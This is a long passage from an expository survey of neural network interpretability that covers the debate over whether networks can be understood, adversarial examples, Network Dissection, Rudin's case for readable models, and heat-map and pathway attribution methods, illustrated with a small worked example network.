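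By contrast, the maker of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, keeps its formula secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin infers from the documentation that people could interpret the model if they were allowed to see it. Publishing the formula would remove most of the mystery around COMPAS, but publication can't help with AlexNet, because researchers already have its weights. Apart from Rudin's, the arguments below all concern systems that their investigators could inspect, so secrecy isn't the difficulty they describe.

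### Random directions and invisible changes

Researchers often interpreted a neuron by finding the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran the same test on random mixtures of neurons. In the small cat-and-dog network, 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h3 is such a mixture, and for the input (3, 1) it equals 7. Each mixture is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and a single neuron is the direction along one axis. For activations φ(x) and a direction v, the test selects the images x with the largest φ(x) · v.

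In a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, while the top images for one random direction in the space of activations shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top images for random directions also seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations, not in individual neurons.

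If Szegedy and colleagues are right, an account that names neurons has no meaningful parts, which supports the claim that no short account exists. But the result does not rule out an account in terms of directions, which the superposition hypothesis later led researchers to look for. The evidence is thin, because Szegedy and colleagues judged the groups of images by eye and did not count how often either kind made sense.

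In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted concept detectors. They assembled images in which people had labelled more than 1,000 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. They then examined the 256 kinds of neuron in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Each kind is repeated across the image. For each kind, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the regions showing each concept. The score was the area shared by both divided by the area covered by either, and they called a neuron a "detector" for a concept if its score was above 0.04.

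Next they rotated the layer, replacing its 256 activations with 256 random mixtures that together hold the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A loss of accuracy can't explain the drop, because a later layer can undo the rotation exactly and produce the same classifications. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, reports a significant drop in both networks it covers.

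The 0.04 threshold is lenient. If the marked regions and the concept's regions are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their area. The automatic labels were also imperfect. Among fifth-layer neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. But the same threshold applied before and after the rotation, so the drop is real. The claim that neurons are no more meaningful than random directions is false for this layer, although researchers still dispute how much single neurons can explain.

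Szegedy and colleagues' other discovery has held up better. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried. The changes that made AlexNet classify a variety of photographs as "ostrich" averaged 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left a network 51% accurate, while much smaller changes chosen to fool it reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images, now called adversarial examples, also fooled networks trained on entirely different data. An explanation such as "it has wheels and windows, so it is a bus" must be incomplete, because the wheels and windows are still there after the predicted class has changed.

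Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued in reply that the main cause of adversarial examples is simple: networks behave too much like plain weighted sums. In such a sum, small changes to every pixel add up if each is in the direction that raises the score. With 150,528 inputs and weights that average 0.01 in size (an invented figure), changes of 0.0065 move the sum by almost 10.

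*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its altered version lie in the same linear region, which in a ReLU network means that they switch on the same neurons. The two images lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the explanation, but a looser version could still be true, because crossing a boundary may change the network's linear formula only slightly.

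### Testing the methods on a chip

Researchers may also fail to understand a system because their methods are unsuitable. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the circuits that add numbers. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that let them record or disable any of the chip's 3,510 transistors while it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

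| Method | Result | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Disable each transistor in turn | 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 186 for only one | No transistor is specific to a game; each helps with simple functions such as addition |
| Compare activity with screen brightness | A few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
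| Infer influence from the timing of activity | Registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator (the store for results), but in *Pitfall* not the reverse | Influence runs in both directions |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

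The methods found real structure in the chip but not its organisation into modules. Electrical engineering students learn that organisation, so a short account of the chip exists, and the experiment therefore doesn't directly support any of the three claims. It is evidence that full access and standard methods are not enough for understanding. But it also weakens the case that neural networks are incomprehensible, because failing to find a short account is poor evidence that none exists. Jonas and Kording attribute the failure to the methods rather than the chip.

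The test was hard because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and the ablation experiment recorded only whether the first image appeared. Jonas and Kording expect ablation to be more informative if the chip repeats a single operation, and note that anyone who knew processors contain adders could have searched for them. Researchers who study neural networks can choose inputs that isolate one task, and can check their methods on networks whose rule they know, as Towell and Shavlik did with invented problems. A method that recovered the registers and adders from the chip's activity alone would answer Jonas and Kording directly.

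### Whether a short account exists

Lillicrap and Kording, whose comparison with Go supports the third claim, point out that a researcher can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. Much of what a network with human-like abilities must store follows from no rule, such as the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording therefore look for understanding in what researchers can describe briefly: the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and the optimisation method.

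Lillicrap and Kording also reject a popular analogy between brains and gases. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, whereas brain cells may each be unique and are shaped by a lifetime of experience. Their argument is about brains, but the neurons in a trained artificial network also differ from one another and depend on their whole training history.

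Their argument assumes that understanding has to be compact. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises a similar but more permissive view from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, that people understand something better when they can generate more information about it while memorising less. On this view, understanding is a matter of degree, so a summary that covers part of a network's behaviour provides some understanding. Knowing the training recipe leaves some questions unanswered. Hinton's two runs of the family-tree network used the same recipe but differed on one held-out fact, and explaining the difference required examining the weights.

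According to Lillicrap and Kording, success in understanding neural networks would mean having a language for describing them that is good enough for programmers to write a powerful image classifier directly, without training it.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott extend the argument to language models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which criticizes attempts to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. They argue that if a paragraph were enough to explain a model, the model could probably be far smaller too. Summaries also tend to leave out rare cases, where the risks often lie.

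Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models with the weather and the brain, complex systems that scientists rarely explain from their smallest parts. Models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which they take as a sign that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one of them. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead. They judge that interpretability had produced almost no returns by May 2025.

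Both pairs support the third claim but disagree about what to do next. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect high-level descriptions to be useful for controlling models, while Lillicrap and Kording expect them to leave out too much detail to do the system's job. Both views can be right, because a description can help someone make a model more honest without being detailed enough to replace it.

The comparison between terabytes and a paragraph applies to a description of the whole model, not to a trace of one answer. Argument can't settle how long such a trace has to be. Many circuit researchers work with features that span several neurons, so they don't always start from the smallest parts. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic and says interpretability has begun to help people understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins. It would be strong evidence against Hendrycks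 and Hiscott if short traces correctly predicted a model's behaviour in rare cases, on inputs the researchers had not used to find the traces.

### Limits in principle and designs nobody can follow

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some limits on explaining AI decisions are permanent. Unexplainability means that, for certain decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation. Both limits mainly concern future systems far more intelligent than people. Yampolskiy accepts that narrow systems, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, can be explained.

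One argument treats explanation as compression. Suppose a network approves a loan using 100 facts about the applicant. An explanation that names the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that contributed, and one that lists every fact and weight is just a copy of the network. A useful explanation must be shorter than the network without losing anything relevant, and Yampolskiy points out that this is not always possible. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight without making two of them identical.

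This proves that some strings can't be shortened, but it doesn't show that a trained network is one of them. Lillicrap and Kording's own evidence suggests that trained networks can be shortened, because researchers could shrink ImageNet classifiers to 100,000 parameters, 600 times fewer than AlexNet has. The small networks were not exact copies, but random numbers could not be shrunk that much.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements about numbers have no proof. If decisions are like true statements and explanations are like proofs, some decisions have no explanation. The analogy fails for a classifier like AlexNet because its calculation ends after a fixed number of steps, so running it always proves which class it assigns. Yampolskiy means a proof that the decision is correct, but a trace of how a network reached "cat" doesn't need to prove that the photograph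 shows a cat.

The remaining argument, that human memory and intelligence are finite, is sound and supports the second and third claims for sufficiently advanced systems. It doesn't establish where the limit lies, and no number of explained decisions could refute it, because it concerns only "certain decisions". Yampolskiy's broader statement, that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable, is easier to test, because a single exact and readable account of a substantial decision by a large network would refute it.

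*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes an AI program that produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors, all of them in theory more sensitive than existing ones. The physicist Mario Krenn and his team could calculate how the designs would perform, even by hand, but after half a year of analysis they still did not understand why the designs worked. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Krenn calls a future full of such solutions the "dystopia of future science".

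In this case the steps can be inspected, but a short account is missing for the detector, not for the program that designed it. Even a complete trace of the program might not reveal why the detector is so sensitive. Krenn and Champion borrow a test from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, by which scientists understand a phenomenon if they can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory about it without calculating them exactly. The rule "cat when x1 is more than 1.75 times x2" passes this test for the small network, because anyone can use it to see at a glance that (10, 1) is a cat.

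Half a year is not long for a problem that hundreds of researchers have worked on for decades. Krenn's group came to understand an earlier computer-designed experiment, a new way to entangle photons published in 2017, and such work usually took weeks. If physicists found the principle behind the new detectors and used it elsewhere, the example would no longer be convincing. Krenn and Champion propose an AI teacher that would explain such solutions with diagrams and exercises. There is some evidence that people can learn from a network this way. Newsroom America describes an experiment in which the Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim gave chess grandmasters puzzles based on concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system. Their scores improved, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas. However, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

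### Using a readable model instead

Rudin concludes that where a decision can seriously harm someone, people should use a model that they can read from the start. She objects to explaining a complicated model with a second, simpler one. The second model must sometimes be wrong, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. It may also use different information. Journalists at ProPublica built a model that approximated COMPAS using race and other factors, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may instead have relied on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

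On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- male and aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- someone with more than three prior offences.

Rudin expects many other problems to have readable models. When data are limited, many different models usually reach nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one.

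Rudin accepts that deep networks can be too complicated to comprehend, the second and third claims, but denies that people have to rely on them. The usual reply is that accuracy requires complexity, and Yampolskiy cites the statistician Leo Breiman for this view. Rudin's best evidence is that simple models often do as well as complicated ones on tables of meaningful facts, such as age and prior offences. For images, Rudin points to networks with an added final layer that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on, and the comparisons determine the class. But the layers underneath, which determine what counts as similar, are still those of an ordinary deep network. It would count against Rudin if every readable model did clearly worse on some high-stakes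 task, despite a serious effort to build a good one. Rudin had worked on many high-stakes tasks without finding one where this happened.

A trace made from a network's own weights and activations avoids the main objection because it is not a second model, but it can still leave out too much. In Rudin's example, two heat maps of the same photograph of a Siberian husky look almost the same, although one marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other marks the evidence for "transverse flute".

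## From 2013: following a decision back to the pixels

The heat maps of Rudin's husky photograph are meant to show how much each part of the picture counted towards a class. Since 2013, researchers have made many such maps by running a network backwards, from one class score through the layers to the pixels. A single backward run covers the whole image, so the paths through the network don't have to be listed. The methods differ in what they pass back at each neuron, and this can change which pixels appear to matter.

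### The deconvolutional network

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which pattern in a photograph had activated a particular neuron. Their deconvolutional network reuses the classifier's own layers in reverse order and learns nothing itself. They ran a photograph through the classifier, kept the activation they were interested in and set all others in that layer to zero. Then they repeated three steps, layer by layer, until they reached the pixels:

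1. Unpool. A pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small block. Zeiler and Fergus recorded where each of these came from and put the values back in those places.
2. Rectify. Negative values become zero, as in a ReLU.
3. Filter. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position. The reverse run uses the same filters, flipped, to send each value back along the connections it came from.

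Each reconstruction looks like a fragment of the original photograph. Fragments from the classifier's second layer showed corners and coloured edges. The third layer responded to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The photographs that most activated one fifth-layer filter seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the filter was responding to grass in the background.

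Zeiler and Fergus also inspected AlexNet and found two faults. Its first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer contained false patterns, which they blamed on the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. They therefore shrank those filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and moved them two pixels at a time. The share of photographs whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. They had also added connections in the middle layers, so the new filters may not account for the whole gain.

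They checked the reconstructions by sliding a grey square over the photograph. When the square covered the part of the photograph that appeared in the reconstruction, the filter's activation dropped sharply. But the filter with the strongest activation did not always respond to the part that mattered most to the classification. In a picture of a car, the strongest fifth-layer filter responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classification depended most on a wheel.

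### Gradient maps

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) measured how much a class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel, and back-propagation computes it for all pixels in one pass. The resulting map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, using the largest of the three channel values for colour images.

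Near the input (3, 1), the example network's cat score is 3·x1 − 4·x2, so the gradient is 3 for x1 and −4 for x2. The map would mark x2 as the more important input, although x1 supplies the evidence for "cat". This ranking correctly shows how sensitive the score is to each input, but it is misleading about where the score came from.

The maps tend to highlight the object. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with a network that had never been trained on object locations. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on them.

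They also showed that a deconvolutional network computes almost the same thing as a gradient, except at the ReLUs. The gradient stops at neurons that were inactive in the forward run, while the deconvolutional network stops wherever the returning signal is negative. Guided backpropagation, which Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, applies both conditions. In the worked network, a signal of 1 sent back from "cat" reaches h1, h2 and h3 as 2, 3 and −1, and the three methods then give different results:

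| Method | Hidden neurons it passes through | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | h1, h3 | 3 | −4 |
| Deconvolutional network | h1, h2 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | h1 | 4 | −2 |

The deconvolutional network includes h2, which was off. Guided backpropagation leaves out h3, the neuron that counted against "cat".

### Relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to divide up the score itself. Each neuron receives a share of the score, called its relevance, and passes it down to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. If a(i) is the activation of neuron i, w(i, k) its weight to neuron k, and R(k) the relevance of k, then i receives from k:

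R(i ← k) = R(k) · a(i) · w(i, k) / Σ over h of a(h) · w(h, k)

The sum runs over all of k's inputs. A neuron's own relevance is the total it receives from the layer above.

In the example network, the cat score of 5 is the sum of 10 from h1, 0 from h2 and −5 from h3, and these three numbers are the neurons' relevances. The inputs x1 and x2 contributed 6 and −1 to h1's sum of 5, so h1 passes 10 × 6/5 = 12 to x1 and 10 × (−1)/5 = −2 to x2. The other neurons follow the same rule.

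| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Passed to x1 | Passed to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | −4 |

The inputs receive +9 and −4, which sum to the cat score of 5. These are the same totals as the sums over paths.

Bach and colleagues require the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, but point out that many rules satisfy this requirement, including some meaningless ones. A popular variant passes relevance only to inputs that raised a neuron's sum. In the worked network, it sends all 5 to h1 and from there to x1, so x2 gets none. Both maps add up to 5, but this one doesn't show that x2 counted against "cat".

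Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the original numbers with less effort: 3 × 3 = 9 and 1 × (−4) = −4. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that the two methods agree when the calculation includes the biases and every activation function is made of straight pieces, as a ReLU is. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also proved that they agree when ReLUs are the only non-linearity.

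Relevance propagation and input times gradient give different results when a network has curved activation functions. Suppose an S-shaped (logistic) neuron has a sum of 4 and outputs 0.98. Relevance propagation can divide the full 0.98 among its inputs, but input times gradient assigns them only 0.07 in total because the curve is almost flat at that point. The results also differ under other relevance rules, such as the one that ignores negative contributions. A smaller difference arises because programs add a constant to the rule's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This constant matters when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that computing relevance through the gradient avoids the division.

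### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps are often speckled and hard to read. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser method that goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer. Each filter k in that layer produces a grid of activations, A(k), one for each position in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get a single weight, α(k), for the filter, and combines the grids:

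map = ReLU(Σ over k of α(k) · A(k))

A cell in a Grad-CAM map is bright if filters that favour the class are active there. The ReLU removes cells where the evidence against the class is stronger, so the map shows only support for it. In AlexNet the grid would be 13 × 13, with each cell about 17 pixels wide. In tests, the maps helped untrained users pick out the stronger of two networks. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse map by a guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

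### A horse classifier that looked for a tag

The best-known discovery made with heat maps concerns a classifier that was not a neural network. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with an older type of system that computes statistics from hand-designed image features. Both recognised horses about equally well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, with average precision scores of 81.6% and 80.5%. Relevance propagation works on both because the older system also calculates its score in stages.

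The deep network's heat maps marked the horse and rider, while the older system's marked the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's tag there, which researchers had not noticed in almost a decade of using the collection.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures, which confirmed the explanation they had drawn from the heat map. When they removed the tag, the older system no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older system classified the car as a horse.

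The deep network was also flawed, because it had learned to use the padding around pictures as evidence for "aeroplane". Its makers had padded the training pictures into squares by repeating the pixels at the edges, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the heat maps by eye, but found it with a program that groups similar heat maps, so that a person can check a few groups instead of thousands of pictures.

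The magazine Eos reported in 2020 that researchers had applied relevance propagation to a network that identified phases of the El Niño climate cycle from sea temperatures, and that the resulting maps matched the known physics. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than the edited horse pictures because it shows only that the maps are plausible.

### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

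In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained photograph classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the first layer. After each step they made new maps of the same photographs and compared them with the original maps. If a method explains what the network learned, its maps should change a great deal.

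| Method | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The maps changed (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | The maps barely changed (fail) |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | The object stayed visible, but the signs were scrambled |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient as the image brightens from black to its actual values, then multiplies the average by the input. In the worked network it also gives +9 and −4. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the mixed result to multiplying by the input, since a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks like a bird.

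The guided backpropagation maps strongly resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. People still find such maps convincing because they expect the evidence to be along the object's outline.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten zero, although this network had learned nothing general about zeros.

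### The dispute over the test

An earlier workshop version of the study had also found integrated gradients insensitive to the weights. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent the method, attributed this finding to how the maps were compared. The comparison ignored signs and included black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical handwritten-digit image and always receive zero from integrated gradients when the starting image is black. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the maps fell to zero. They did not claim that this made the method's maps trustworthy. The later version of the study reports results both with and without signs.

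A more general objection is that an untrained network may highlight the right thing by accident. In a picture of one digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks with a known right answer. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the class. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs in an untrained network but only the espresso in a trained one. The paper gives example maps without counting how often this happened, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that the method ignores the network altogether.

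In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned how such checks score maps. They proved that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because one noisy map is never similar to another. They also argued that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised, because a patch of grass that the lower layers ignore stays irrelevant. Many networks also have connections that skip a layer, so randomising that layer can leave the class scores largely intact.

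Binder and colleagues then used a different test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did clearly better than gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation test. Several of these researchers had invented relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their proof about noise doesn't depend on that. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank methods that pass.

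The original warning still applies to ordinary photographs of a single object. On these, guided backpropagation produces much the same maps for trained and untrained networks, so the maps reveal little about what a particular network learned. The method does respond to training when the task separates the evidence from the rest of the image. Its good results in the blurring test do not contradict the warning, since outlines probably matter to most image classifiers and any method that marks them will tend to score well.

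### Testing heat maps in 2026

Researchers still have no agreed way to tell whether a heat map is right because, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains, people can label where an object is but not which evidence a network used. A common test nevertheless checks whether the map falls on the object, so a perfectly faithful map of the horse-tag classifier would fail by highlighting the tag.

The alternative is a deletion test like those Jacovi and Goldberg describe, but the result depends on how the researcher deletes the pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists the choices that matter: the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether the test follows the score of the predicted class or the correct class. Any replacement may also produce an image unlike those the network was trained on.

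Which map counts as more faithful can also depend on how faithfulness is defined. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes published measures that rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), one measure checks only whether the values add up to the change in the score, so methods designed to add up pass it automatically. For the worked network, (9, −4) and (5, 0) would both get full marks.

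The disagreement shows up in experiments. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) scored Grad-CAM on three kinds of image network, using 90 versions saved at different levels of accuracy. One measure of faithfulness showed no consistent relationship with accuracy. On other measures, the maps of two newer designs scored as more faithful than those of the older VGG-16.

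Even methods that passed the randomisation test sometimes give poor results. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered a ResNet's confidence by only 0.03 to 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM can therefore mark pixels that hardly affect the network's confidence. For a small vision transformer with a different kind of map, deleting the top 5% of pixels lowered confidence by 0.36, and deleting the top 20% lowered it by 0.59. Both the network and the method differ between the two cases, so the comparison doesn't show which is responsible for the gap.

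*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of Grad-CAM and its relatives, still lists standardized evaluation and causal faithfulness as open problems. Studies use different layers, image sizes and thresholds, which makes their scores hard to compare. Until that changes, it is safest to use heat maps as the horse study did, to suggest hypotheses and then test them by editing the image.

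### Where the evidence was, but not what the network did with it

Even a perfectly faithful heat map leaves out most of the calculation, because it relates the input to the output without showing the steps between them. A bright patch over a dog's face could come from a network that detects eyes, one that responds to the texture of fur, or one that combines the two. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that an ideal explanation would extract "the whole causal chain from input to output", and that none was available.

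The map for the worked network is ambiguous in the same way. The +9 for x1 is the sum of +12 through h1 and −3 through h3, so the map does not show that x1 counted both for and against the class. A network with no hidden neurons that computes 3·x1 − 4·x2 would produce the same map.

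## From 2018: finding the critical path for a single image

In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues tried to find the steps that a heat map leaves out. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, they switched off as much of a network as they could without changing its answer for a single photograph, and treated what was left as the route the image takes.

They call the result "critical data routing paths". It is a set of neurons in every layer and all the connections between them, rather than a path in the strict sense of a chain through one neuron per layer. Later researchers call such a set a "pathway".

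### A gate on every channel

The grid of activations from one filter in a convolutional layer is called a channel. Wang and colleagues multiply every channel by a number of its own, the control gate λ. A gate of 1 leaves the channel unchanged and a gate of 0 switches it off. The 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 4,224 channels, so it needs 4,224 gates. The trained weights stay as they are, and the procedure learns a separate set of gates for each image:

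1. Run the image through the network and record the probability p of each class.
2. Set every gate to 1.
3. Run the image through the gated network to get new probabilities q.
4. Move each gate a small step in the direction that lowers the objective below, keeping it between 0 and 10.
5. Repeat the last two steps 30 times. Of the gate settings that leave the top class unchanged, keep the one with the lowest objective. If there is none, leave every gate at 1.

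The objective is:

minimise −Σ over classes i of p(i) · log q(i) + γ · Σ over gates k of |λ(k)|, with every λ(k) ≥ 0

The first term is smallest when the gated network gives the same probabilities as the original. The second term adds a penalty for every open gate, weighted by γ, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.05. The method doesn't use the correct label, so it also finds a pathway when the network's answer is wrong.

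For the input (3, 1) in the cat-and-dog network, the objective is lowest when the gate on h1 is about 0.31 and the other two are closed. The cat score is then 3.1 and the dog score −1.5, which gives cat a probability of 99.0% instead of the original 99.3%. The pathway is therefore h1 alone. It leaves out h3, which lowered the cat score by 5, because scaling h1 down gives almost the same probabilities without opening a second gate.

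Wang and colleagues applied the method to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, VGG-16 needed only 13.5% of its channels, or about 570, to give the same top class. With only those channels, the correct class was among the top five predictions for 88.5% of the photographs, compared with 90.0% for the full network. Two simpler methods, which removed the weakest 2% of weights or channels at a time until the class changed, kept about 89% of them.

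A pathway of this size is much smaller than the network but still has far too many paths for a person to read. If the open gates are spread evenly over the layers, only about one path in 200 billion remains, but for a small image that leaves more than 10^43 paths.

To check that the open channels mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them and put the other channels back. Removing the 1% with the largest gate values, which is five or six channels per image, lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points. Removing the whole pathway lowered it almost to zero. This is good evidence that the network needs these channels, though comparing it with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen active channels would make it stronger.

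### What the gates have in common

Wang and colleagues grouped images with similar gate values, one layer at a time, and found that the groups matched the classes better in higher layers. Within a class, the groups reflected how the photographs were composed. For the tench, a freshwater fish, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers squatting with their catch. A third contained unusual pictures, including a rotated one.

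Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared such groupings for 100 classes. They judged the groups based on gates more consistent in 52% of comparisons and those based on the activations of the last pooling layer in 22%.

An adversarial image, one altered slightly to fool the network, has gates similar to the original's in the lower layers. In higher layers, its gates become less like the original's and more like those of the class the network mistakes it for. This change was clear when the network mistook an altered image of a tabby cat for a "car wheel", but hard to see when it mistook one for a "tiger cat", because the two cat classes already have similar pathways.

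Wang and colleagues used this difference to train detectors of adversarial images. They measured the detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more likely to be adversarial than a random unaltered one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.92, even when the training set had only one image per class. They tested only attacks designed to make the network output a chosen class, because other attacks usually change the output to a class similar to the original and are harder to detect.

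### Tracing back the largest contributions

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, found that learning a set of gates took 106 seconds per image for AlexNet and 406 seconds for the much deeper ResNet-50. Their alternative, the "effective path", needs no learning. It is based on the software engineering practice of recording which parts of a program run for a given input.

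The method starts at the predicted class and works backwards. For each neuron j it has reached, it ranks the incoming connections by their contributions, activation times weight, and keeps the smallest set K that satisfies:

Σ over k in K of a(k) · w(k, j) ≥ θ · z(j)

Here z(j) is the neuron's sum before the fixed function, and θ is a threshold, usually 0.5. The neurons at the other end of the chosen connections join the effective path, and the method repeats the step for each of them until it reaches the pixels.

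For the input (3, 1), half of the cat score is 2.5, and h1 alone supplies 10. Half of h1's sum is also 2.5, and x1 alone supplies 6. The effective path is therefore x1 → h1 → cat, which is a single path in the strict sense. Its contribution is +12, more than twice the cat score, because the method takes the largest positive contributions first and stops before reaching any negative ones.

A connection is either on an effective path or not, so Qiu and colleagues can merge the effective paths of many images. Even when merged over a whole training set, the paths left out most connections. They covered 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5 (a small digit classifier), 17.2% in VGG-16, 20.5% in AlexNet, 22.2% in ResNet-50 and 41.7% in Inception-v4. Accuracy fell as soon as they began switching off parts of the merged path.

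They also merged the paths for each digit in LeNet-5 into one. To compare two digits, they divided the number of connections on both paths by the number on at least one. This ratio averaged about 0.5. It was about 0.35 for the digit 1, which has an unusual shape, and 0.6 for 5 and 8, which look alike.

### Detecting altered images by their paths

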